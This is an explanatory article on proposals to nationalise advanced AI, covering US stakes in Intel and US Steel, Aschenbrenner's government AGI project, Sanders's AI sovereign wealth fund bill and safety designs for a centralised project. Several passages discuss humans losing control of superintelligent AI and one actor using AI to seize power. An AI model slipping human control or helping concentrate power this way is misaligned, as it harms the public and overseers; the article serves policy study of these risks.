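# Nationalising advanced AI: would government control reduce risk, and who would hold it?

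## What it means to nationalise advanced AI

Nationalisation means that a state takes ownership of a company or an industry and gains the right to direct it. Governments have nationalised railways, coal mines and banks. The proposal to nationalise advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is newer. It raises the questions of whether companies or a state should build the most capable AI, and whether the answer depends on who ends up in charge of it.

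The leading AI developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Whoever controlled such a system could gain great economic and military power, but some researchers fear that nobody would be able to control it. Interest in government shareholdings in AI companies crosses party lines in the United States. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) names both President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders among those drawn to the idea.

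In late 2026 the frontier developers, meaning those who build the most capable models, are companies. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among the top laboratories. China's leading developers are also private or partly private firms. No government has disclosed a frontier project of its own. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes the force, which Trump announced in October 2026, as a team of four that coordinates federal AI work, so it is not such a project.

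### Ownership, control and centralisation

Arguments about nationalisation often run together ownership, control and centralisation, which can vary separately.

Ownership means holding a company's shares, and so having a claim on its profits. In August 2025 the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for 9.9 percent of its stock. Intel's announcement called the stake passive. The government received no board seat and no special right to information, and it promised to vote with the board on nearly everything.

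Control is the power to decide what a company does. For an AI company, that means deciding which models it trains, who may use them and when it releases them. The clearest recent example is US Steel. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought it in 2025, the American government made its approval conditional on a "golden share", a special security that carries no economic interest but lets the government appoint one director and veto certain decisions. That September, US Steel announced that it would close its works at Granite City, Illinois, which would have put 800 people out of work. The administration vetoed the closure, as the *Harvard Law Review* recounts in *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*.

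Centralisation concerns the number of separate projects. A state that bought Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would own three projects if it left them to compete, but only one if it merged their staff, chips and models. The companies could also merge into one project without any state involvement. In the debate over AI, a "government project" usually means a single programme, owned or directed by one state, that brings together the development of the most capable AI.

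The American government owns part of Intel but has given up most of its means of directing the company, while at US Steel it has no claim on the profits but can keep a plant open. Owning more of a company can even weaken a government's control over it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a state with shares in an AI company may become less willing to investigate it, hold it liable for harm or break it up. A large enough stake does bring control, however. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department sought 51 percent of Pure Lithium, a battery start-up, according to a Reuters report discussed in the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*. The company offered 9.9 percent, the same share as in Intel, and the department refused.

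### From regulation to takeover

Most proposals for AI lie somewhere between leaving the companies alone and taking them over. In rough order of how much the state takes on, the main forms are these:

- Regulation sets general rules for every developer and leaves each to run itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Congress for more of it on 30 November 2026; Axios lists independent audits among his suggestions, along with a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next.
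- A binding order tells a particular company what it must or must not do, as when the US government had Anthropic restrict access to its Fable 5 model in 2026. Amodei's plan would give the government a standing power to block the training or release of a model.
- A minority stake gives the state a share of the profits and, depending on the terms, some votes. OpenAI has reportedly floated the idea that each leading AI company hand over 5 percent, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.
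- In a public-private partnership the company stays private but works with state support, such as chips, electricity, secure buildings or contracts, and the state asks for something in return. India's government already supplies domestic AI firms with public money and computing power, and Kalash cites reports that it may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI.
- In a full takeover the state owns the company and directs it.

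The US government now commonly holds minority stakes in companies, though mostly outside AI development. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its figure from a Cato Institute count that includes chipmakers, mining companies and the golden share in US Steel. A large stake can also be temporary. During the financial crisis that began in 2008, the US government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for roughly 60 percent of the company, then sold the shares at a loss of about $10 billion (OPB, *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company*, 2025).

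A state can buy a company from willing sellers or expropriate it, which means taking it against the owner's will, with or without compensation. Heavy special taxes or orders can amount to expropriation even if the owner keeps the title. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, by the journalist Ackerman (2026), called for public seizure, and some readers thought he wanted to rescue the owners. He corrected them in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026): "Give them $20 and bus fare". Paying full price would cost far more. Employees' shares in Anthropic alone are worth an estimated $232 billion, according to figures in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

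Soft nationalisation leaves AI companies privately owned but increases government control over them through orders, contracts, rules and vetoes. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats outright seizure as the last step in a sequence. The state first demands information about models and computing clusters, then requires its permission for some training runs or releases, and later draws the companies into classified work and secure facilities. Formal takeover becomes a serious option only if these measures fail to satisfy officials or if a crisis strikes.

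A state could also take charge of the resources AI developers depend on without taking over the developers themselves. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim recalls that the US Congress rejected Henry Ford's bid for a government dam and factories on the Tennessee River, and that public control of the region's electricity grew instead under the Tennessee Valley Authority. Advocates who draw on that precedent want a larger government role in computing capacity, electricity and data infrastructure, and in some models with defence uses.

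Writers disagree about how much of this counts as nationalisation. Kalash includes equity stakes, subsidies and the allocation of computing power, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. If the term requires both state ownership and the right to direct the developer, no state is known to have nationalised a frontier developer. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but it matters in practice because someone who watches only for a change of ownership could miss most of a shift in control.

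### The control problem and the political problem

A government might nationalise advanced AI to address two different problems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished them in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions that AI empowers use it for the common good.

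Solving the control problem does not solve the political problem, or the reverse. A dictator whose AI obeys him perfectly has solved the control problem, but everyone else faces the political problem at its worst. An accountable, well-meaning public agency that loses control of its AI has solved only the political problem, and its good intentions would not help much.

Some measures also help with one problem but worsen the other. Bostrom's main example is the closeness of the race between developers. Suppose an AI is finished except for six more months of safety work. A developer with a long lead can wait, but one with rivals close behind may lose the lead to someone less careful. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safeguards. The same holds if safety makes the system slower. Close competition therefore worsens the control problem,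 but it has a political advantage, since no single developer is likely to get far enough ahead to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom cautioned, however, that agreement on anything, including limits on new weapons, may be harder to reach in a world with many independent holders of powerful AI.

Centralisation reverses the trade-off. With no domestic rivals, a single project could take its six months, but fewer people would be in a position to resist whoever ran it. The size of the safety gain is less certain, because a national project would still have foreign competitors.

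*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) illustrates that last difficulty by rating the risks of several possible futures. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI. They compare a US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide, with other scenarios, including continued private development under light regulation. They judged the risk of misuse by malicious or careless actors to be low under the national project and high under light regulation, since a central authority can impose safeguards and limit the spread of dangerous systems. They rated the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule high under the national project and medium under light regulation, and the risk of losing control over the AI itself high under both.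 These ratings are the two researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but they show how someone can accept the case for central safeguards and still think the project unacceptably dangerous. Barnett and Scher would prefer the capacity for an internationally coordinated halt.

Bostrom remarked that if outsiders knew more about what AI could do, government control would become more likely, because officials could see when and where to intervene. He found it unclear whether that would be good or bad, and wrote that it might depend "on who would control advanced AI if it is not nationalized". The value of a takeover is then the difference between what the government would do with AI and what that other person or body, the counterfactual controller, would have done with it.

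In practice the comparison is between quite small groups of people. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, yet outside shareholders have little say over its board. According to NPR, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. The seven founders could dissolve the trust if they all agreed and a majority of the voting shareholders joined them. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests against the public good. But experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide latitude to judge its own success.

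Control by "the state" can be just as narrow. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) told the company that he, as president, held the golden share. If a government controlled an AI company, a legislature, an independent agency or one elected person might hold that control, and the reasons for trust or alarm would be very different in each case.

### Five positions and three disputes

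Five positions recur in the debate. Some people want one state to direct AI development for safety and security reasons, so that it could impose safeguards and protect the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model and that a thief could copy. Others, including Ackerman, support public ownership on democratic grounds because they object to a few very rich people owning a technology on which other people's jobs and freedom depend. A third group, whose view is close to that of The Cairo Review, mainly predicts that governments will take control gradually and mostly leave ownership where it is. Opponents of a takeover fear that it would concentrate power and that officials would manage the work badly. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sees the present proposals as the latest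 in a long line of calls for political control of new technology. A fifth group would spread ownership across countries. Under Bostrom's 2025 proposal, called open global investment, companies would build AGI, people and states worldwide could buy their shares, and those shares would be protected against expropriation.

A person can hold more than one of these views. It is quite possible to expect soft nationalisation and to dread it.

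Much of the disagreement comes down to three questions:

1. Would a government project be safer than competing companies? It might end a race at home and sharpen one abroad.
2. How much does the identity of the controller matter? If any builder of AGI would probably lose control of it, a change of owner achieves little; if the control problem is solvable, the owner's character and constraints matter enormously.
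3. How does open technical information affect the chance of seizure? Bostrom suspected that publishing methods and code would make expropriation less likely by leaving less for a government to take. He also noted that shared methods would make computing power a more important advantage, and governments have some ability to control that.

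## The case for a government project on safety and security grounds

The best-known case for a government project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He was writing about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which he expected soon after AGI. He generally distrusted heavy state involvement in industry but made an exception for AI. He also thought the US government would step in whether or not anyone advised it to.

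The argument has five steps:

1. Advanced AI will decide which countries hold military power.
2. Companies cannot keep their model weights from foreign intelligence services.
3. Companies that compete with one another cannot afford to pause when a system looks unsafe.
4. A single state-backed project with a lead over foreign rivals could spend part of that lead on safety.
5. Officials who answer to voters have a better claim to command such a system than a chief executive has.

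Someone could accept the first two steps and still prefer to leave the companies in charge, with the state protecting them, so the case for a takeover depends on the other three.

### Military power

Aschenbrenner predicted that by the early 2030s superintelligence would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete. He had in mind hacking beyond human skill, new biological weapons, and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it used them. If AI systems could do ten years of research in one, a country a few months ahead might have weapons that its rivals could not counter. He called this advantage "decisive" in the chapter summaries published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), which introduce him as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI.

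The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a similar argument that November. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, and all 12 members approved the report. A journalist in The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare", and critics also dispute the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

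The commission's proposal was milder than its name suggests. It wanted the government to have the power and money to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the project's supplies a "DX rating", the top priority for American defence orders, which would oblige suppliers to fill its orders first. Neither measure would transfer ownership of a company or address safety, and a programme "dedicated to racing" has no obvious reason to slow down. The commission therefore supports the first step of the argument much more clearly than the fourth.

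Nobody can yet test the claim that a few months' lead in AI would decide a war, but there is better evidence that armed forces want advanced AI. A US commission's 2026 report describes the Chinese army's efforts to obtain Nvidia's most advanced chips for military AI, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. The commission also judged that China remained well behind in computing power, largely because of American export restrictions.

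Military importance does not in itself require public ownership. Aschenbrenner expected the government's relationship with AI labs to resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which make weapons for the government but belong to their shareholders. He acknowledged that nuclear weapons are a stricter precedent, since private firms may make the components but may not possess an assembled bomb.

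### Stolen models

Copying a frontier model's weights costs very little compared with training the model. A thief would need chips to run it but could skip the research and the training run. Aschenbrenner thought that China could easily steal the weights and the methods used to produce them, and that a private company probably could not withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory already.

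The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers. Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company then met the third level, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against states requires the fourth or fifth. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* RAND's finding that keeping model weights from a determined state may be impossible without government assistance. Companies may have improved their security since those assessments, but after the November 2026 elections Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it seemed "entirely possible" that China was stealing weights from American companies.

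Capabilities can also leak through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models in this way. Some Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the answers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Stronger protection for the weights would not prevent this, because the copier needs only the model's answers. A government project could keep its best model from the public, but a private company could do that too.

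Aschenbrenner proposed security measures that go well beyond ordinary corporate practice. Researchers would undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material and have less freedom to leave. The state would guard the data centres against attack. He claimed that security alone made a government project necessary.

His reasons do not show that the state needs to own AI companies. He wrote that a company would need "extensive cooperation" from the intelligence agencies, but they could cooperate with a private company. Belfield describes security rules that would become stricter as models improved, with the agencies advising on the highest levels of protection. Wiblin suggests that Congress could forbid companies to train more powerful models until they had fixed their security. Centralisation would still help, because one site and one staff are easier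 to guard than several. But rival companies could share a secure facility, so even this advantage does not require state ownership.

### Time for safety work

Theft of model weights also undermines safety. A careful developer gains little by pausing if a less careful one has stolen its weights and carries on. Aschenbrenner went further, arguing that American precautions would not matter after such a theft, because everyone would depend on the precautions of China and North Korea.

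Competition at home also puts any company that pauses at a disadvantage, as Bostrom argued, and Aschenbrenner thought it could push every company to race. Merging the American companies would remove the domestic rivals and, by pooling researchers and chips, might also lengthen the lead over foreign rivals. If the merged project were nine months ahead of China, it could spend six months on safety and still finish first. With a two-month lead, the merger would allow only a short delay.

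Regulation might achieve the same pause without a merger. If a rule required every American developer to wait, none would fall behind another by waiting. Amodei suggested a pause of this kind to Congress. Neither the rule nor a government project would bind foreign developers.

Aschenbrenner accepted that regulation might be appropriate if AI developed slowly, but he expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation helps to build the next more quickly. He imagined having to decide, in the middle of one, whether to delay the next training run by three months. Tests of whether a model does what its makers want have become ambiguous, and a delay might make the results clearer, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thought regulators used to spending years on standards could not cope when the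 situation changed every week.

Much of the case for a government takeover therefore depends on how fast AI improves. A regulator has time to examine a model and order a halt if dangerous advances are months apart, but if they are days apart, someone with the authority to stop the work has to be there already. A government could place such a person inside a private company, but with several companies it would have to coordinate several simultaneous decisions, while a single project would need only one.

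A project with time to spare must also choose to use it for safety. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to beat authoritarian governments and gain "breathing room", but officials could use those months to build more powerful weapons. He was not confident that a government would handle these decisions competently. Models of racing and the safety records of earlier state programmes help in judging how likely a project would be to slow down. In principle, a single project could slow down for safety, which competing companies would find very hard to do.

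### Who gives the orders

The last step is about legitimacy, which would matter even if a company could make AI perfectly safe. Aschenbrenner feared that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. Employees might be unable to stop this, because AI would already be doing most of their work. He also worried that an employee could misuse a system unnoticed, because the laboratories had weak internal controls.

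His answer was to rely on institutions that had already withstood a long test. The American armed forces could seize power, but laws, courts, elections and officers' refusal to follow illegal orders have restrained them. The country does not give private companies nuclear arsenals as a further check on the military. By contrast, he wrote, the special arrangements for governing AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was probably referring to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

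The comparison is persuasive where those restraints would apply to the project, but secrecy could remove many of them. Neither Congress as a whole nor the vice-president knew about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner wanted to avoid repeating that and suggested that the Senate confirm the officials in charge. A project that answered only to the president would have a much weaker claim to legitimacy than one that Congress funded and supervised.

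Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has expressed some sympathy for public control. In March 2026, when asked what would happen if the US government tried to nationalise OpenAI or other AI projects, he said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", as Cassel reports in *Sam Altman wonders*. According to Coinlive, he said that he could not predict the outcome and that nationalisation did not seem very likely on the current course. He called close cooperation between governments and AI companies very important, but he was not asking for a takeover.

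Sam Altman later gave his staff a clearer account of what he feared. Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a memo in which he considered three futures. He could accept an independent global authority that supervised all developers, or a joint global laboratory that did all the work. In the third future, which he called terrible, one company uses its AI to eliminate its competitors and gains control of the technology and much of the economy. Both acceptable futures are international, so they lend little support to a project run by one country.

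Other supporters of centralisation would also involve several countries. Belfield proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which he argued could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than a project run by large technology companies or a single state. It would begin with a pilot and expand gradually before absorbing the remaining projects. Aschenbrenner also wanted allies to take part, partly because they could check American power. He would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety commitments. Companies could pursue civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing used what it learned from military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

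### What a central project could build in from the start

Aschenbrenner admitted that hardly anyone had worked out how to organise such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse took up that question after interviewing experts in AI safety and governance. She asked how the US government could reduce the risks if it centralised AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should.

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that because nobody knows how hard it will be to control systems more intelligent than people, the project should keep measuring that difficulty. Its leaders should remain willing to give up the race if the evidence suggests control is too difficult. They also need a plan for using their advantage if they succeed, without resorting to violence, taking away other countries' sovereignty or provoking an attack. She thinks this may prove impossible, in which case the project should put diplomacy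 first.

Her design depends on leaders hearing bad news quickly. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in the computing effort behind a model, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. The threshold for reporting an ability would be well below the threshold for stopping work, to give leaders time to act. For emergencies she looks to CRITIC, a system set up by the US government in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Researchers with safety concerns could also use a formal dissent procedure, in which someone else would present their case to keep them anonymous. The procedure would have to resolve disputes as well as record them.

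Technical staff and project leaders could each trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe before development could pass certain checkpoints. A board of technical experts would approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what existing systems are allowed to do, and Congress would make the board's decisions binding. Internal auditors would examine how the project handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

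Some features deal with dangers specific to a race between states. One group would track rivals' progress and prepare for theft of model weights, threats of military action and an attempt by insiders to seize power. Another would develop ways to verify compliance with an international agreement to limit AI, possibly through controls built into chips. The board would limit how far AI systems could speed up AI research, and human oversight would increase as the research accelerated.

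A law could impose most of these measures on private companies, including reports, audits, protected dissent and pauses, without giving the state any ownership. The main gain from centralisation is that one board could stop all the country's leading AI work at once. The board's independence would be very important, because the president or the armed forces might press it to continue when a rival seemed close. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving development as it is.

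### The forecast in late 2026

Aschenbrenner described his main claim as a prediction about what governments would do, and left open "whether it's good". He predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre in about 2026 or 2027, and that "some form of government AGI project" would follow by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity. He expected the intelligence explosion to have begun by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to arrive by 2030.

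He also expected officials to act late and then very quickly, as they had before. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full American effort did not begin until December 1941. In 2020 Congress approved emergency spending worth more than a tenth of national income within weeks of the Covid outbreak. If he is right, a lack of preparation in 2026 is only weak evidence against his forecast.

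The mood around AI has become somewhat more sombre. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the November 2026 elections. Later that month, Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

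This alarm has mostly led to calls for restraint. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) asked for a bipartisan commission and described Congress and the president as "far from consensus" on the government's role. Democrats won both houses in November, but they lack the votes to override a veto by Trump, who opposes binding AI regulation. Meanwhile, private investors are still funding frontier development. Goble, in *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty*, reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November, for a total of about $81 billion.

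Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, but the leading laboratories have not merged and no government has announced a project like the one he described. The forecast will be hard to judge because it is loosely worded. He wrote that the project need not involve "literal nationalization" and might take the form of defence contracts or a joint venture between the government, AI companies and cloud providers. A few more military contracts would satisfy only the loosest reading, but a merger of the leading laboratories under government direction by the end of 2028 would clearly prove him right.

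## The case for public ownership on democratic grounds

Other supporters of nationalisation worry less about national security than about who makes the decisions about AI. They argue that people could lose their jobs, their privacy and possibly their lives because of AI, so the public should own and direct the companies that build it. They want civilian institutions whose decisions voters can see and change, unlike Aschenbrenner's project, which would depend on secrecy.

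### Why the public might have a claim

Senator Bernie Sanders makes the best-known version of this case in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an essay for The New York Times. He argues first that companies trained their models on books, songs, computer code and conversations from millions of people, mostly without asking or paying. He compares this shared knowledge to oil, which Norway and Alaska have used to build public funds. He also argues that AI will affect everyone, while a few billionaires make the decisions with "virtually no democratic input".

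These reasons support different remedies. If the complaint is unpaid work, a royalty would settle it and leave the companies in charge. Only a share in decisions would resolve the complaint about power, even if the companies had paid for every sentence they used.

Critics mostly attack the first reason. They argue that everyone builds on earlier work, and Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) gives the libertarian reply that "influence does not create ownership". This reply is weaker where a company copied whole works for training. But even if copyright owners win their lawsuits, the damages would go to them and not to the public.

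The companies' own predictions support the second reason. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) points out that executives who expect AI to devastate people's livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. Some socialists disagree with the remedy. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects that employers want AI to make labour cheaper and that a new owner would not change this. The objection is especially strong against a public fund that depends on AI profits, since the fund might earn the most when AI replaces the most workers.

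In Europe, Italy's Five Star Movement has called for "state-run" AI to protect public institutions from large technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) replies that private Italian or European companies could also keep data under national rules.

### Turning failed companies into national laboratories

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose a takeover that would begin only if investors abandoned the two companies. They think a collapse is possible because a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months. The best models also perform similarly, which keeps prices down, and open-source and Chinese developers give away models that are only a few months behind.

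The government would split each company in two. The part that invents products would become a national laboratory overseen by Congress. The part that runs models in data centres would operate like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what it could charge. Executives and investors would receive no generous payouts, and researchers would earn civil service pay.

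The laboratories would take no advertising money and train only on properly licensed data. They would cooperate on research, which could save some of the computing power that rivals now spend on similar training runs. They would also stop pursuing AGI, a goal Schneier and Sanders consider fanciful and anti-social, and concentrate on making AI useful.

Their doubts about AGI help explain why they are so relaxed about openness. If nobody can build superintelligence, publishing a model gives an enemy little, but if somebody can, two public laboratories that declined to try would leave the attempt to Google and foreign developers. Senator Sanders takes the possibility of superintelligence more seriously and writes of a "very real fear" that AI could come to act independently, with catastrophic results.

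The proposal's timing is also a problem. The takeover would start only if investors abandoned the two companies, which is unlikely while they keep a commanding lead. If they lose that lead because models become cheap and many developers give them away, owning the two companies would give the public little power over AI.

Investors were still backing the AI companies in December 2026, as Anthropic's share sale showed. Il Foglio reported in September that OpenAI had postponed its own listing, but OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

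In Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dustin Guastella argues that if taxpayers have to save the AI industry, as they saved the banks in 2008, they should own it afterwards.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Sanders wants the public to take a stake in AI companies while they are still valuable. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate, which would put half of each large AI company into a public fund. The bill covers businesses that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics or very large models. That would include Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, as well as the model developers.

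Each company would issue new shares to the government until the government held half of every class. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Existing owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued shares to anyone else, including employees, it would have to give the government an equal number to keep the public's stake at half. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest.

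The government would pay nothing for the shares. The bill calls the transfer a tax, but the Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* calls it confiscation and cites the constitutional requirement that the government pay fair compensation for property it takes. The American Action Forum, another critic, says the bill would override company rules that normally give boards or shareholders a say over new shares.

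A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. These rules would make the commission more independent of the president than the arrangement at US Steel, where he holds the golden share himself.

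Company directors normally have to consider shareholders' financial interests. The fund's directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment first, even at a cost to the company, and nobody could sue them for doing so. The commission would publish its votes at least every three months.

One clause could greatly limit the plan's value for safety. To protect competition, it bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates their competitive conduct. A simultaneous pause by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might count as such coordination. The commission could then only press each company separately to slow down, and each would fear losing ground to the others. Sanders says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", but his bill would probably need an exception for joint safety measures to give them that ability.

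The payout to the public is also uncertain. Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year could give each American more than $1,000, or about $350 billion in total. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to cover this. If the money came from dividends instead, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year, because the public would own half the shares and every share receives the same dividend. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends. Congress would have to authorise the spending in any case, and might end up selling shares or borrowing to fund it.

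Estimates of the fund's size also vary widely. The Washington Examiner values a half stake in the seven leading AI companies at about $2.5 trillion, a little over a third of the senator's figure.

Sanders introduced the bill with no official cosponsors (Fortune, 2026), and Roll Call (2026) considered it unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. It was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The new Democratic majorities could take up a new version, but Trump could veto it.

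### Taking everything

Ackerman thinks a half share is too little, partly because people outside the laboratories cannot tell whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. Some AI researchers warn that their own products might kill everyone, but the companies stand to gain from looking powerful before they sell shares. Public owners could look for themselves, although they would learn little if the state then classified the work.

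Ackerman also complains that the companies are helping to set the limits on their own conduct. Anthropic has backed a draft bill under which regulators would block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. Ackerman describes this as permission to kill up to 50. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful. His stronger objection is that a company should not have so much influence over the threshold.

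One of Ackerman's readers pointed out that France paid heavily for the industries it nationalised in the 1980s. Ackerman rejects that model. He calls the dispute "a sovereignty question" and wants to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct some private production for national defence.

That choice fits poorly with his democratic aims, because the act gives power to the president, who in late 2026 is Trump. The act's main powers concern orders and supplies rather than the ownership of companies, so a confiscation like the one he describes would probably need a new law and a long court fight. He did not propose a bill, and his stated purpose was to make the American left more comfortable with taking over industries.

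### The smaller stakes on offer

Trump has shown more interest in buying or receiving shares, with the Intel deal as his model. The government paid for its Intel stake with $5.7 billion in grants it had already awarded but not yet handed over, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). Intel gave up shares for money it had largely expected to receive anyway. Trump suggested the stake to Intel's chief executive days after calling for him to resign, according to CBS News, so this was not an ordinary deal between investors.

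On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and make the public partners "in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The White House did not say how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with the shares. Fortune reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a national wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares towards Trump Accounts, which are federal investment accounts for children.

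OpenAI had already proposed a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no shares. By July it was in early talks about giving the government a 5 percent stake in the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Kalash thinks such an arrangement could win AI companies public trust and political cover. Alex Karp, who heads the software company Palantir, told CNBC that AI companies had begun to welcome government involvement in order to shift their legal liabilities, as Il Foglio recounts. Karp is not a neutral observer, since Palantir sells AI software to governments and businesses.

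Anthropic had proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI, but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that the company had not discussed government ownership with the administration. Around the start of October, TIME asked Trump about stakes in the two companies, and he answered "I might", according to CoinGape.

By early December 2026 none of this had led the government to announce a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. Trump's attention had moved to Nvidia. In late November he told the New York Post, of taking a stake in the company, "maybe I should do it". White House officials said the idea was serious, though he had not raised it with Nvidia. Bessent objected that Nvidia did not need government aid, as Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports.

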